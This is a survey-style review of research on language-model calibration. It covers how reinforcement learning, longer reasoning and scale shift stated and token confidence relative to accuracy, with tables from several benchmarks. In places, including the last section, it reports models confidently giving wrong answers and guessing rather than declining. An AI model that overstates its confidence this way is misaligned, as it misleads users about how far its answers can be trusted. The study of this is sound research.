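A very overconfident model might still be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, tested this by calculating AUROC separately for each question, using the average log probability per token as the confidence score. Average AUROC fell steadily as GRPO raised accuracy. On AIME 2025, it ended at 0.63 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and at 0.54, barely above chance, for one with 7 billion.

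Wang and colleagues help explain this by proving that, for small updates and without the division by σ, GRPO's updates are the same as those that would widen the average difference in score between right and wrong answers. But a wider average difference doesn't guarantee a better ranking. If two right answers each score 1 point above a wrong one, both pairs are in the correct order and the average difference is 1. If the differences become 5 and −1, the average rises to 2, but only one pair is still in order. So GRPO doesn't have to improve the ranking, though the proof doesn't show that it must make it worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the decline they observed happens because GRPO overfits easy examples, which raises the probability of right and wrong answers together.

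Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, found a more favourable result. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems, using a different method for each. The methods were GRPO, SFT on a stronger model's correct solutions, and on-policy distillation, in which the stronger model guides the student token by token on the student's own attempts. They measured confidence by how concentrated the next-token probabilities were, once before the model began to reason and again as an average over the finished solution.

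The score before reasoning should show which problems the model will solve. In a more practical test after reasoning, the researchers sampled many solutions to each problem and took a majority vote, first among all of them and then among only the most confident tenth.

| | AUROC before reasoning | Vote among all solutions | Vote among the most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
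| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The model trained with GRPO gave the worst confidence scores before reasoning and the most useful ones after it. Its AUROC of 0.320 before reasoning is well below chance, so it tended to be more confident about the problems it would fail. Reversing the scores would give an AUROC of 0.680, so they still contained information, but a user would have to know to reverse them.

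Early in its reasoning, the GRPO-trained model was almost equally confident in its right and wrong solutions. Its confidence in the two differed only once it had committed to an approach. Li and colleagues link this to the reward, which depends on the outcome and so doesn't train the model to recognise a hard problem in advance. When they measured confidence over only the last 40% of each solution, voting among the most confident 5% of solutions reached 63.5% accuracy.

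The gain from 57.4% to 62.8% is an average over four tests, and more than half of it comes from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 29.3% to 40.7% on just 30 problems. Choosing the single most confident solution gave 56.9%, slightly worse than the ordinary vote. The study covers only mathematics and one starting model. Its result may be more favourable than that of Wang and colleagues because the starting models and confidence scores were different. A vote among the top tenth also needs good ranking only at the top, while their measure covers every pair of right and wrong answers.

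A model can be severely overconfident and still rank its answers well, because ranking depends only on the order of its confidence scores. If it gives every right answer a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.97, its AUROC is a perfect 1. But if half its answers are wrong, its average confidence is 0.98, which is 48 points above its accuracy.

Something similar happened to Qwen3-4B after GRPO. When Xie and colleagues sorted its answers to common-sense questions into ten equal groups by confidence, nine had an average confidence of 1.000 to three decimal places. Yet accuracy was 54% in the least confident of those nine groups and 98% in the most confident. The differences in confidence that indicated which of these answers to doubt were too small to show in a rounded percentage.

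A program can still sort answers by such tiny differences in confidence, but a fixed threshold doesn't work well. Xie and colleagues built a system that looked up documents whenever the model's confidence in a trivia answer was below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%. After SFT, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%, so the threshold gave the operator much more control over how often the system looked up documents.

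## Longer reasoning before an answer

Researchers separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of reinforcement learning by keeping the model fixed and changing only how much it writes before answering. They set a token limit, cut the chain of reasoning short, or switch the model's reasoning mode on and off.

### Two opposed mechanisms

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, suggest that a model may commit to an early guess and then argue for it. Their lock-in hypothesis has three steps:

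1. The model makes a first guess, which may be right or wrong.
2. It writes its reasoning one token at a time. The guess already influences the text, so the model tends to add tokens that support it.
3. It states a confidence that depends on how consistently the reasoning supports the guess.

Under this hypothesis, longer reasoning makes a model more confident, but its final answer is only as accurate as its first guess. If the first guess is right 60% of the time and further reasoning raises average confidence from 70% to 95%, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 10 percentage points to 35.

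Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, argue for the opposite effect. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to consider alternatives, notice a contradiction and backtrack. Because the model states its confidence after writing out any doubts, that confidence should be lower when the answer is weak.

Both hypotheses allow the answer to stay the same throughout the chain, but they differ on which answers gain confidence. Lock-in raises confidence in right and wrong answers alike. Checking should widen the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers, so AUROC should rise as the chain gets longer.

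### Evidence that confidence outruns accuracy

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash could predict the confidence labels on 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The scientists who wrote the reports had labeled each statement as low, medium, high or very high confidence, and these labels were hidden from the model. The researchers scored the labels from 0 to 3 and called the model overconfident when its average score was above the experts' average. They ran a similar test with the International Agency for Research on Cancer's ratings of the strength of the evidence that various substances and exposures cause cancer.

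On the climate statements, the model's overconfidence rose from 6% without reasoning to 21.3% with a budget of 384 tokens. On the cancer ratings, it rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small budget, fell to about 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. On the cancer ratings, accuracy dropped from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model reasoned at all, and ended at 62.2%.

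However, the experts' confidence in a statement is different from the model's confidence in its own answer. If the model predicts "high" where the experts chose "medium", it has overrated the scientific evidence, but the prediction doesn't show how confident the model is that it's right. The model might give that prediction only a 40% chance of being right, and if 40% of such predictions were right, it would be well calibrated in the usual sense. The experiment therefore shows that some reasoning made Gemini overrate evidence, but it doesn't show that reasoning made Gemini overconfident in its own answers. The increases Lacombe and colleagues quote also occur within the first 2% of the range of budgets they tested.

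The same model predicted 88.3% of the climate labels correctly when it could search the web, and Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than longer reasoning. But the label appears at the end of each statement in the published reports, so the model may simply have looked up the answers.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* compared models' stated confidence with whether their answers were correct. It tested o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning effort on five sets of questions. From low to high effort, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude, but only on questions that the model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on those questions is always zero, so ECE equals average confidence. Both models therefore became more confident in wrong answers to those questions, as lock-in predicts.

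These questions can't show whether confidence outran accuracy overall, because the selection leaves out every question that longer reasoning corrected. Averaged over all the questions and both models, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration. The results varied by task:

- On graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and ECE fell by 5.5 points. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence rose by about 5 points, half as much as accuracy.
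- On StrategyQA, a set of questions that require implicit reasoning steps, neither accuracy nor calibration changed much.
- On SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more.

This pattern suggests that confidence grows faster than accuracy mainly when a question depends on a fact the model never learned and can't deduce, such as an obscure date, rather than on something it can work out, such as a physics problem.

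### Evidence that longer reasoning exposes doubt

Yoon and colleagues report that reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary ones in 33 of 36 comparisons, but most of those comparisons were between separately trained models. Qwen3-32B is one exception, since it can answer with reasoning on or off. In the main results, its figures with reasoning on are identical to those of another model, QwQ, on all six sets of questions, so one model's figures are probably a copying error.

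In another test by Yoon and colleagues, Qwen3 described its confidence in words, such as "highly likely". Reasoning cut its ECE on trivia questions from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778, while accuracy rose by only 2.5 points. The results were less favourable when Qwen3 gave its confidence as a number. On a second set of factual questions, reasoning left ECE almost unchanged (0.379 without it, 0.380 with it) but raised AUROC from 0.659 to 0.725.

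To see how confidence develops, the researchers cut each chain at every 10% of its length, from 0% to 100%, and made the model give its answer and confidence at each point. They used factual questions because accuracy on these changed little as the reasoning went on. The reasoning models' calibration and AUROC generally improved steadily, as the checking hypothesis predicts. Ordinary models showed no consistent improvement when they reasoned step by step, and on one set of questions their Brier scores were best before any reasoning.

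Yoon and colleagues then edited the chains of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, to see which parts mattered. They used GPT-4.1 to remove one kind of content at a time, then had R1-Distill-Qwen-32B read the edited chain and give its answer and confidence again. In a separate test, they dropped the passage where the model assessed its confidence. The table shows the results on trivia questions.

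| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage about confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No chain | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking from the chains left only a straight argument for the final answer. Accuracy was almost unchanged, but ECE nearly quadrupled, to slightly higher than with no reasoning. This result partly supports both hypotheses. A one-sided chain made the model overconfident, as lock-in predicts, but the model's own chains were not one-sided. The editing also shortened the chains and made the model rely on text it hadn't written, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of backtracking.

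Examples of this style of reasoning also helped models that had no special training for it. With three examples, the ECE of GLM-4-32B, an open model, fell from 0.150 to 0.029 on trivia, and its accuracy rose from 78.3% to 80.0%. But making reasoning models continue by adding "Wait" to the end of a finished chain did not reliably improve calibration. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than its quantity.

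*Reasoning about Uncertainty* also tested having a fresh copy of the model read the first copy's reasoning and estimate how likely the answer was to be right. Average ECE rose slightly with a neutral instruction but generally fell with an instruction to look for flaws, especially on SimpleQA. The second reading improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with 90% to 95% confidence almost doubled.

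### Problems with several solutions

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, tested models on problems where stopping too early is a likely cause of overconfidence. They asked the models to list every valid course timetable under a set of constraints, or every subset of a list of numbers that adds up to a target. They compared each model's stated confidence with its recall, the share of all valid solutions it found.

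Longer reasoning reduced overconfidence. In three model families, the versions that reasoned at length had ECEs at least 18% lower on the timetables than those that reasoned briefly. Two of these comparisons were between different models, but the third used Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and off. When the researchers interrupted models after different numbers of rounds of reflection, they found that recall rose and confidence fell with more rounds. This is the clearest evidence in the study that longer reasoning itself reduced overconfidence. Longer chains of reasoning also correlated with lower confidence, but difficult problems may cause both.

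The remaining overconfidence was severe. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B found 10.0% of the valid timetables and had an ECE of 0.772. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 87%.

The wording of the prompt may explain part of that gap. The model was asked how confident it was in its "proposed answer", which could mean that the listed solutions are valid or that the list is complete. On the number problems, Qwen3-8B found only 21.2% of the solutions, but 86.0% of those it listed were valid. Its average confidence, calculated in the same way, was about 90%. That is far too high if the model was judging completeness, but close to well calibrated if it was judging validity.

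Guan and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to "cognitive rigidity", in which a model settles too early on a few lines of reasoning. As preliminary support, they found that when Qwen3-8B reasoned at length, its middle layers spread attention over more of the text. This is consistent with a broader search, but it doesn't show that narrow attention caused the overconfidence.

### Answering only above a threshold

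*Is That Your Final Answer?* (Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme, 2025) found that more reasoning made a model's confidence more useful for deciding when to answer. The researchers gave two open models, DeepSeek R1-32B and s1-32B, the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 math competition, with reasoning budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens. If a model tried to stop early, they added "Wait", and when the budget ran out, they made it answer. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the tokens in its final three-digit answer. The model declined to answer if its confidence was below a threshold, set at either 0.5 or 0.95.

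As the reasoning budget grew, R1 found more right answers and its average confidence in them rose. At the higher confidence threshold, it answered more problems, but its accuracy on the problems it answered sometimes fell. When that happened, more wrong answers must have passed the threshold too.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how heavily errors are penalised. Suppose that 5 answers pass the threshold with a small budget and all are right, while 20 pass with a large budget and 17 are right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, the score rises from 5 to 14. If a wrong answer loses 20 points, the score falls from 5 to −43. Jurayj and colleagues propose that developers report results under the one-point penalty as well as the usual scoring, which doesn't penalise errors. With the one-point penalty and a threshold of 0.95, R1 clearly beat s1 at large budgets,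 although the two were about equally accurate when they had to answer every question.

### The lock-in study's figures

Hiremath and Hiremath tested the lock-in hypothesis on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, using 47 trick questions. They told the model to answer directly, reason briefly, work step by step, or try several approaches and check its work, but set no token limits. In the table, average confidence is their reported accuracy plus their reported gap.

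| Instruction | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence gap | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points | 0.044 |
| Reason briefly | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points | 0.104 |
| Work step by step | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points | 0.050 |
| Try several approaches | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points | 0.015 |

The ECE figures can't be right, because ECE is never smaller than the overconfidence gap. A gap of 24.5 points requires an ECE of at least 0.245, but the reported figure is 0.015. Every row has the same problem. Averaging over the three runs doesn't explain it, because the rule holds in each run and therefore for the averages.

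The paper's main claim, that ECE rises and falls as reasoning gets longer, depends on these figures, but its accuracy and gap figures mostly conflict with that claim. From the first instruction to the last, accuracy rose by 27.8 points and confidence by only 3.0, so the gap halved. The gap did widen between brief and step-by-step reasoning, because accuracy fell by 8 points, but with so few questions, a drop of that size could be due to chance.

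Another problem is selection, because only 42% of all responses contained both an answer and a confidence score that the researchers could use. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that an unsure model may be less likely to give a number, which would make the remaining answers look too confident. If the share of usable responses also varied with the instruction, the rows cover different sets of questions.

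The lock-in model assumes the lock-in it is meant to explain, because it has no step in which reasoning changes the first guess. The rise in accuracy suggests that the AI model often did change its guess, and Hiremath and Hiremath accept that real models can do so. They point to a logic question that the AI model answered wrongly with full confidence under both of the first two instructions, but one repeated error is weak evidence. Lock-in is still a plausible explanation for some errors, and the rising confidence on persistent errors in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* is better evidence for it.

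### Tests on newer models

Results from 2026 show no steady trend. In *ConfidenceBench*, the Brier score for OpenAI's GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, then stayed about the same at high effort (0.121). The score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so the improvement may partly reflect more correct answers.

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini models to estimate health statistics and give a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Depending on the model and the effort level, the ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time. More effort made the ranges wider, so the models became less confident, but the increase in how often they contained the true value was not statistically significant. The median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%, and a slightly wider range around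 an estimate that far off will often still miss the true value.

*GIM* (2026) helps explain where accuracy can keep up with confidence, although it didn't measure confidence. It measured how much each increase in reasoning effort raised recent models' ability on a log-odds scale. Going from medium to high effort added 0.26 for logical reasoning but only 0.12 to 0.13 for world knowledge. On the simplest version of such a scale, these gains would raise a 50% chance of success to about 56% and 53%, respectively.

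The effort that a researcher requests may also differ from the effort that a model makes. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, recorded how many reasoning tokens models used under three budgets:

| | Budget of 1,024 | Budget of 4,096 | Budget of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
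| Qwen3 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning budget eightfold barely changed how much it reasoned, because the service relaying the requests converted every budget to the same effort setting. DeepSeek R1 exceeded the smallest budget in 79% of its responses. Researchers who report only the requested budgets could therefore mistake two nearly identical conditions for a test of longer reasoning.

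Kraishan studied biases in decisions rather than confidence. One was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an irrelevant number in the question. This resembles lock-in on an early guess. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce the biases in any model. Telling the models to restate the numbers in the question before answering lowered anchoring on all five questions that tested it, although five are too few to rule out chance.

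### Comparing the designs

| | Task | Change in reasoning | Confidence measure | What it was compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacombe and colleagues | Rating scientific evidence | Budgets of 0 to 24,576 tokens | Predicted expert label | Experts' label |
| *Reasoning about Uncertainty* | Five sets of questions | Low to high effort | Stated | Correctness |
| Yoon and colleagues | Factual questions | Chains cut at 0% to 100% | Stated | Correctness |
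| Guan and colleagues | Listing all solutions | More rounds of reflection | Stated | Share of solutions found |
| Jurayj and colleagues | Competition mathematics | 500 to 8,000 tokens | Token | Correctness |
| Hiremath and Hiremath | Trick questions | Four instructions | Stated | Correctness |
| *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* | Health statistics | Several effort levels | Width of a 95% range | Whether the range held the true value |

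The type of task explains some of the disagreement, because confidence is more likely to rise faster than accuracy when reasoning can't produce the missing fact. But it doesn't explain why Yoon and colleagues found better calibration on factual questions while *Reasoning about Uncertainty* found worse calibration on SimpleQA. The studies covered different ranges of reasoning length, which may explain part of this difference. Yoon and colleagues started from no reasoning and found no reliable gain once they pushed models past their natural stopping point. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* started from models already reasoning at low effort. Models may find most of the useful reasons for doubt early in their reasoning, then mainly add support for their answer. The two studies also used different models and questions, so this explanation needs a direct test.

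Lacombe and colleagues' results don't necessarily contradict this explanation, even though the increases they quote came from the first few hundred tokens. They compared predicted labels with experts' labels, and a model can overrate the evidence for a statement without being too sure of its own answer.

The result could depend on how confidence is measured, even with the same model and questions. Yaldiz and colleagues found that after a long chain, token confidence in the final answer mostly reflects how clearly the reasoning points to that answer. It can therefore be close to 100% even when the chain is full of doubts. Stated confidence can take those doubts into account. Sampled confidence can be too low, as it was for base models that reasoned about mathematics.

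## What models say about their confidence as they improve

A finished model reflects the combined effects of pretraining, tuning, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Outsiders often can't see a commercial model's token probabilities, so comparisons of released models mostly use stated confidence. Sampled confidence was well calibrated even in small base models, but stated confidence in small finished models is already close to its maximum, and accuracy has to rise to match it.

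### Eleven small models

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Jianru Shen tested eleven instruction-tuned models from three families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. The correct option came first in all 817 TruthfulQA questions, so a model could have scored 100% by always choosing the first letter. Shen shuffled the options before testing the models, which lowered that strategy's score to 24.8%.

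Median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both sets of questions, but accuracy varied widely. The table shows two of the families on ARC-Challenge. The last column adds ECE to accuracy, which gives the highest average confidence the model could have had. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, the sum equals its actual average confidence.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Highest possible average confidence |
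|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 94.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 | 94.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 0.544 | 95.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 | 96.0% |

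Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, accuracy rose by 58 points and average confidence by roughly 11. In the Gemma 3 family, accuracy rose by 64 points and confidence by about 2. Shen concludes that larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy rose towards a fixed level of confidence, not because they hedged more. The one exception was between the 1.5B and 3B versions of Qwen2.5, where accuracy rose by 8.5 points but expected calibration error (ECE) also rose slightly, so confidence probably grew a little faster than accuracy.

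The pattern was the same on TruthfulQA, though accuracy was lower. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 22.4% to 78.5% from the smallest model to the largest, while its ECE fell from 0.631 to 0.129. Shen also reworded the prompt for three of the models. Their accuracy changed by at most four points and their median confidence stayed between 90% and 95%, so the original wording doesn't explain the overconfidence.

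### Lower calibration error, but little warning of mistakes

Stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. AUROC was close to 0.5, the level of chance, for the models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and no higher than 0.655 for any model. Gemma 3 12B got about one in nine science questions wrong, and although its ECE on them was low, its AUROC was only 0.509.

Correcting the stated numbers afterwards has limits too. Temperature scaling can be applied to a stated confidence c by dividing its log-odds by the temperature T:

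$$\ln\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. A temperature of 2 reduces the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%, and a temperature of 100 reduces them to about 1.02 to 1, or 50.5%. No temperature can bring the confidence below 50%. If a model's confidence is always above 50% but it is right less than half the time, its ECE must stay above 0.5 minus its accuracy. Qwen2.5 0.5B was right on 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions, so its ECE could not fall below 0.276. With the best temperature, it was 0.283. This limit affected eight of the 22 combinations of model and question set.

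Platt scaling avoids the limit by also adding a constant to the log-odds. For Gemma 3 1B on the science questions, temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling cut it to 0.030. But the corrected scores mostly amount to giving every answer about a 25% chance of being right. Like temperature scaling, Platt scaling doesn't help pick out the wrong answers.

Shen then asked which models could answer unsupervised if at most 20% of their answers could be wrong. For each combination, a sample of 200 questions served to look for a confidence threshold that would meet this limit with 95% certainty. Only three combinations qualified:

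- Qwen2.5 14B on ARC-Challenge, where it could answer 99.8% of the test questions and got 8.1% of those wrong.
- Qwen2.5 7B on ARC-Challenge, where it could answer 93.3% and got 10.8% wrong.
- Qwen2.5 14B on TruthfulQA, where it could answer 43.6% and got 14.2% wrong.

No model qualified at a 10% limit. The test is strict because it allows for luck in a small sample and for the number of thresholds tried. With 20 possible thresholds, a model that answered all 200 questions could get at most 24 wrong (12%) and still qualify at the 20% limit. Failing therefore doesn't prove that a model's error rate is above the limit. Gemma 3 12B failed on ARC-Challenge although it got only 10.8% of the test questions wrong. Shen also applied thresholds from ARC-Challenge to TruthfulQA, and all five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 points.

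### Leading models on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) covers larger models over a longer period. It is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. Models give a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer. The leaderboard reports accuracy and a calibration error that resembles ECE but squares the difference in each group:

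$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,(\mathrm{conf}_m-\mathrm{acc}_m)^2}$$

On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o, from 2024, had an accuracy of 2.7% and a calibration error of 89 points, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the paper describing the test. By autumn 2026, the most accurate model on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39 points.

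The leaderboard doesn't report average confidence, but accuracy and calibration error put limits on it. The overconfidence gap can't be larger than the RMS error, because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. If the model isn't underconfident in any group, the gap also can't be smaller than the square of the RMS error, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. So

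$$\mathrm{RMS}^2 \le \text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy} \le \mathrm{RMS}$$

GPT-4o's value of 0.89 has a square of 0.79, so its average confidence was between about 82% and 92%. The table gives the same calculation for other models. The 2026 figures come from the copy of the leaderboard in Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* article, dated 1 May 2026.

| | Year | Accuracy | Calibration error | Range for average confidence |
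|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 2.7% | 89 | 82–92% |
| o1 | 2024 | 8.0% | 83 | 77–91% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 25.3% | 50 | 50–75% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2026 | 44.3% | 38 | 59–82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 4.6% | 88 | 82–93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 21.6% | 72 | 73–94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2026 | 46.4% | 51 | 72–97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 4.1% | 84 | 75–88% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2025 | 7.8% | 75 | 64–83% |
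| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 36.2% | 47 | 58–83% |

Google's models fit the pattern in Shen's results, since their accuracy rose by 42 points while their average confidence could have stayed at about 90%. OpenAI's models don't fit it, because GPT-5 was far more accurate than GPT-4o but must have been less confident on average. GPT-5's average confidence was at most 75%. The lower limit for GPT-4o's average confidence is fairly safe, since a model that is right only 2.7% of the time can't be very underconfident.

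Models with nearly the same accuracy can also differ greatly in confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 46.44% and a calibration error of 51, while another model on the Scale Labs leaderboard had an accuracy of 46.50% and an error of 20. By the same calculation, Gemini's average confidence was at least 72%, and the other model's was at most 67%. Similar differences existed a year earlier. In August 2025, when GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, at 25.3%, models with accuracies of about 19% to 22% had calibration errors ranging from 34 to 72.

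High accuracy limits the overconfidence gap, since confidence can't exceed 100%. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 80.2% of questions correctly on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of the questions released in September 2026, so its gap there can't be more than 19.8 points.

### Selected questions and wrong answer keys

The early calibration errors on HLE look worse than they would on ordinary questions because the organisers selected questions that models got wrong. Several leading models tried each question before human experts reviewed it. The organisers kept a question only if the models could not answer it and, for multiple-choice questions, did worse than random guessing on average. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed.

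Such a filter can make even a perfectly calibrated model look very overconfident. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions at 80% confidence and gets 200 wrong. On a test of only those 200 questions, its accuracy would be 0%, its average confidence would be 80% and its calibration error would be 80 points.

The filter should affect later models less, because they weren't used to select the questions, though they may share some of the earlier models' mistakes. Part of the fall in calibration error could therefore have happened without models getting better at judging their answers. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI also list models released after the test separately, because those models' developers had access to the questions.

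Errors in the answer key also make models look more overconfident than they are, because a confident correct answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI research tools, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the test's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The test's makers ran their own check and found an error rate of 18%.

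In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 641 unchanged, corrected 1,170 and could not settle the other 689. Some of the corrections affected only the worked solution, which doesn't count towards a model's score. They then tested seven models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections. The table shows five of the models.

| | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, corrected | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, corrected |
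|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 45 | 36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 56 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 40 | 32 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 56 | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 73 | 63 |

For each model, calibration error fell by about as much as accuracy rose. Average confidence hardly changed across the full set, so nearly all the improvement in calibration came from fairer questions and marking. Confidence rose by about 2 to 11 points on questions whose faulty wording was repaired, which suggests that the models had detected some of the faults.

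The corrected key may be slightly biased towards the models. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as supporting evidence when they checked and repaired questions, although human experts made the final decisions. The calibration errors are large even with the corrected key, so errors in the original key explain only part of the overconfidence. Neither the errors in the original key nor the possible bias in the corrected one affects the confidence that models stated, so GPT-5 was still less confident than GPT-4o.

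### Newer models away from the ceiling

Other recent tests also include models whose confidence isn't always near 100%. *ConfidenceBench* uses 200 private questions, including some whose answers a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On these unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, but they were right more often. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four of the test's question types.

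Within each generation of models, the larger one had the better Brier score. Part of that advantage may be higher accuracy, which also improves the score. Newer models weren't always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models, had the worst score of all, 0.367, behind the older Gemini 2.5 models. Almost all its stated confidences were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

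Stated confidence also varied widely in a test of whether models could tell photographs of people from AI-generated portraits. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared a group of models from June 2026 with the leading models from July. Most of the June group were overconfident. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for example, had an average confidence of 87.5% and an accuracy of 58.3%, averaged over the two kinds of image. The July leaders were nearly calibrated, and GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence differed from its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Their confidence was also a better guide to which answers were right. The largest difference between a model's confidence when right and when wrong was 7.8 points in the June group and 12.4 points in the July group.

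In Sánchez's audit of how AI agents answer questions, GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident when it stated a confidence of 90% or more. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right. Across the models Sánchez tested, which came from six laboratories, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80%, and only 9% had one below 50%.

On some tasks, stated confidence depends more on which model is answering than on whether the answer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* found large, consistent differences in average confidence between six leading models. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. The task was to guess an author's age from a short text, which may offer few clues to the right answer, so this result may not carry over to questions with clearer evidence.

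None of these comparisons can show that more training caused a change in confidence. A new model may differ from the previous one in its size, training text, preference data, reinforcement learning and reasoning budget all at once, and its developer may also have trained it to state its confidence more accurately. Even models in one family can differ in more than size. Shen's smaller Llama models, for example, came from version 3.2 and the largest from version 3.1. Comparing released models shows what users get, but finding the cause requires experiments that change one part of training at a time.

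### Wrong answers and declined questions

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer, which tests of stated confidence often ignore. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) compared successive models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, up to GPT-4. Early models often avoided a question, either by declining or by giving a reply that didn't answer it. Larger and more heavily tuned models were right more often, but they also gave plausible wrong answers much more often where earlier models had avoided the question. Human checkers often missed errors on difficult questions.

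That trend has not held for every later model. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini was about as accurate as the older o4-mini but guessed far less often. When o4-mini didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 99% of the time instead of declining to answer. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, the figure was 33%.

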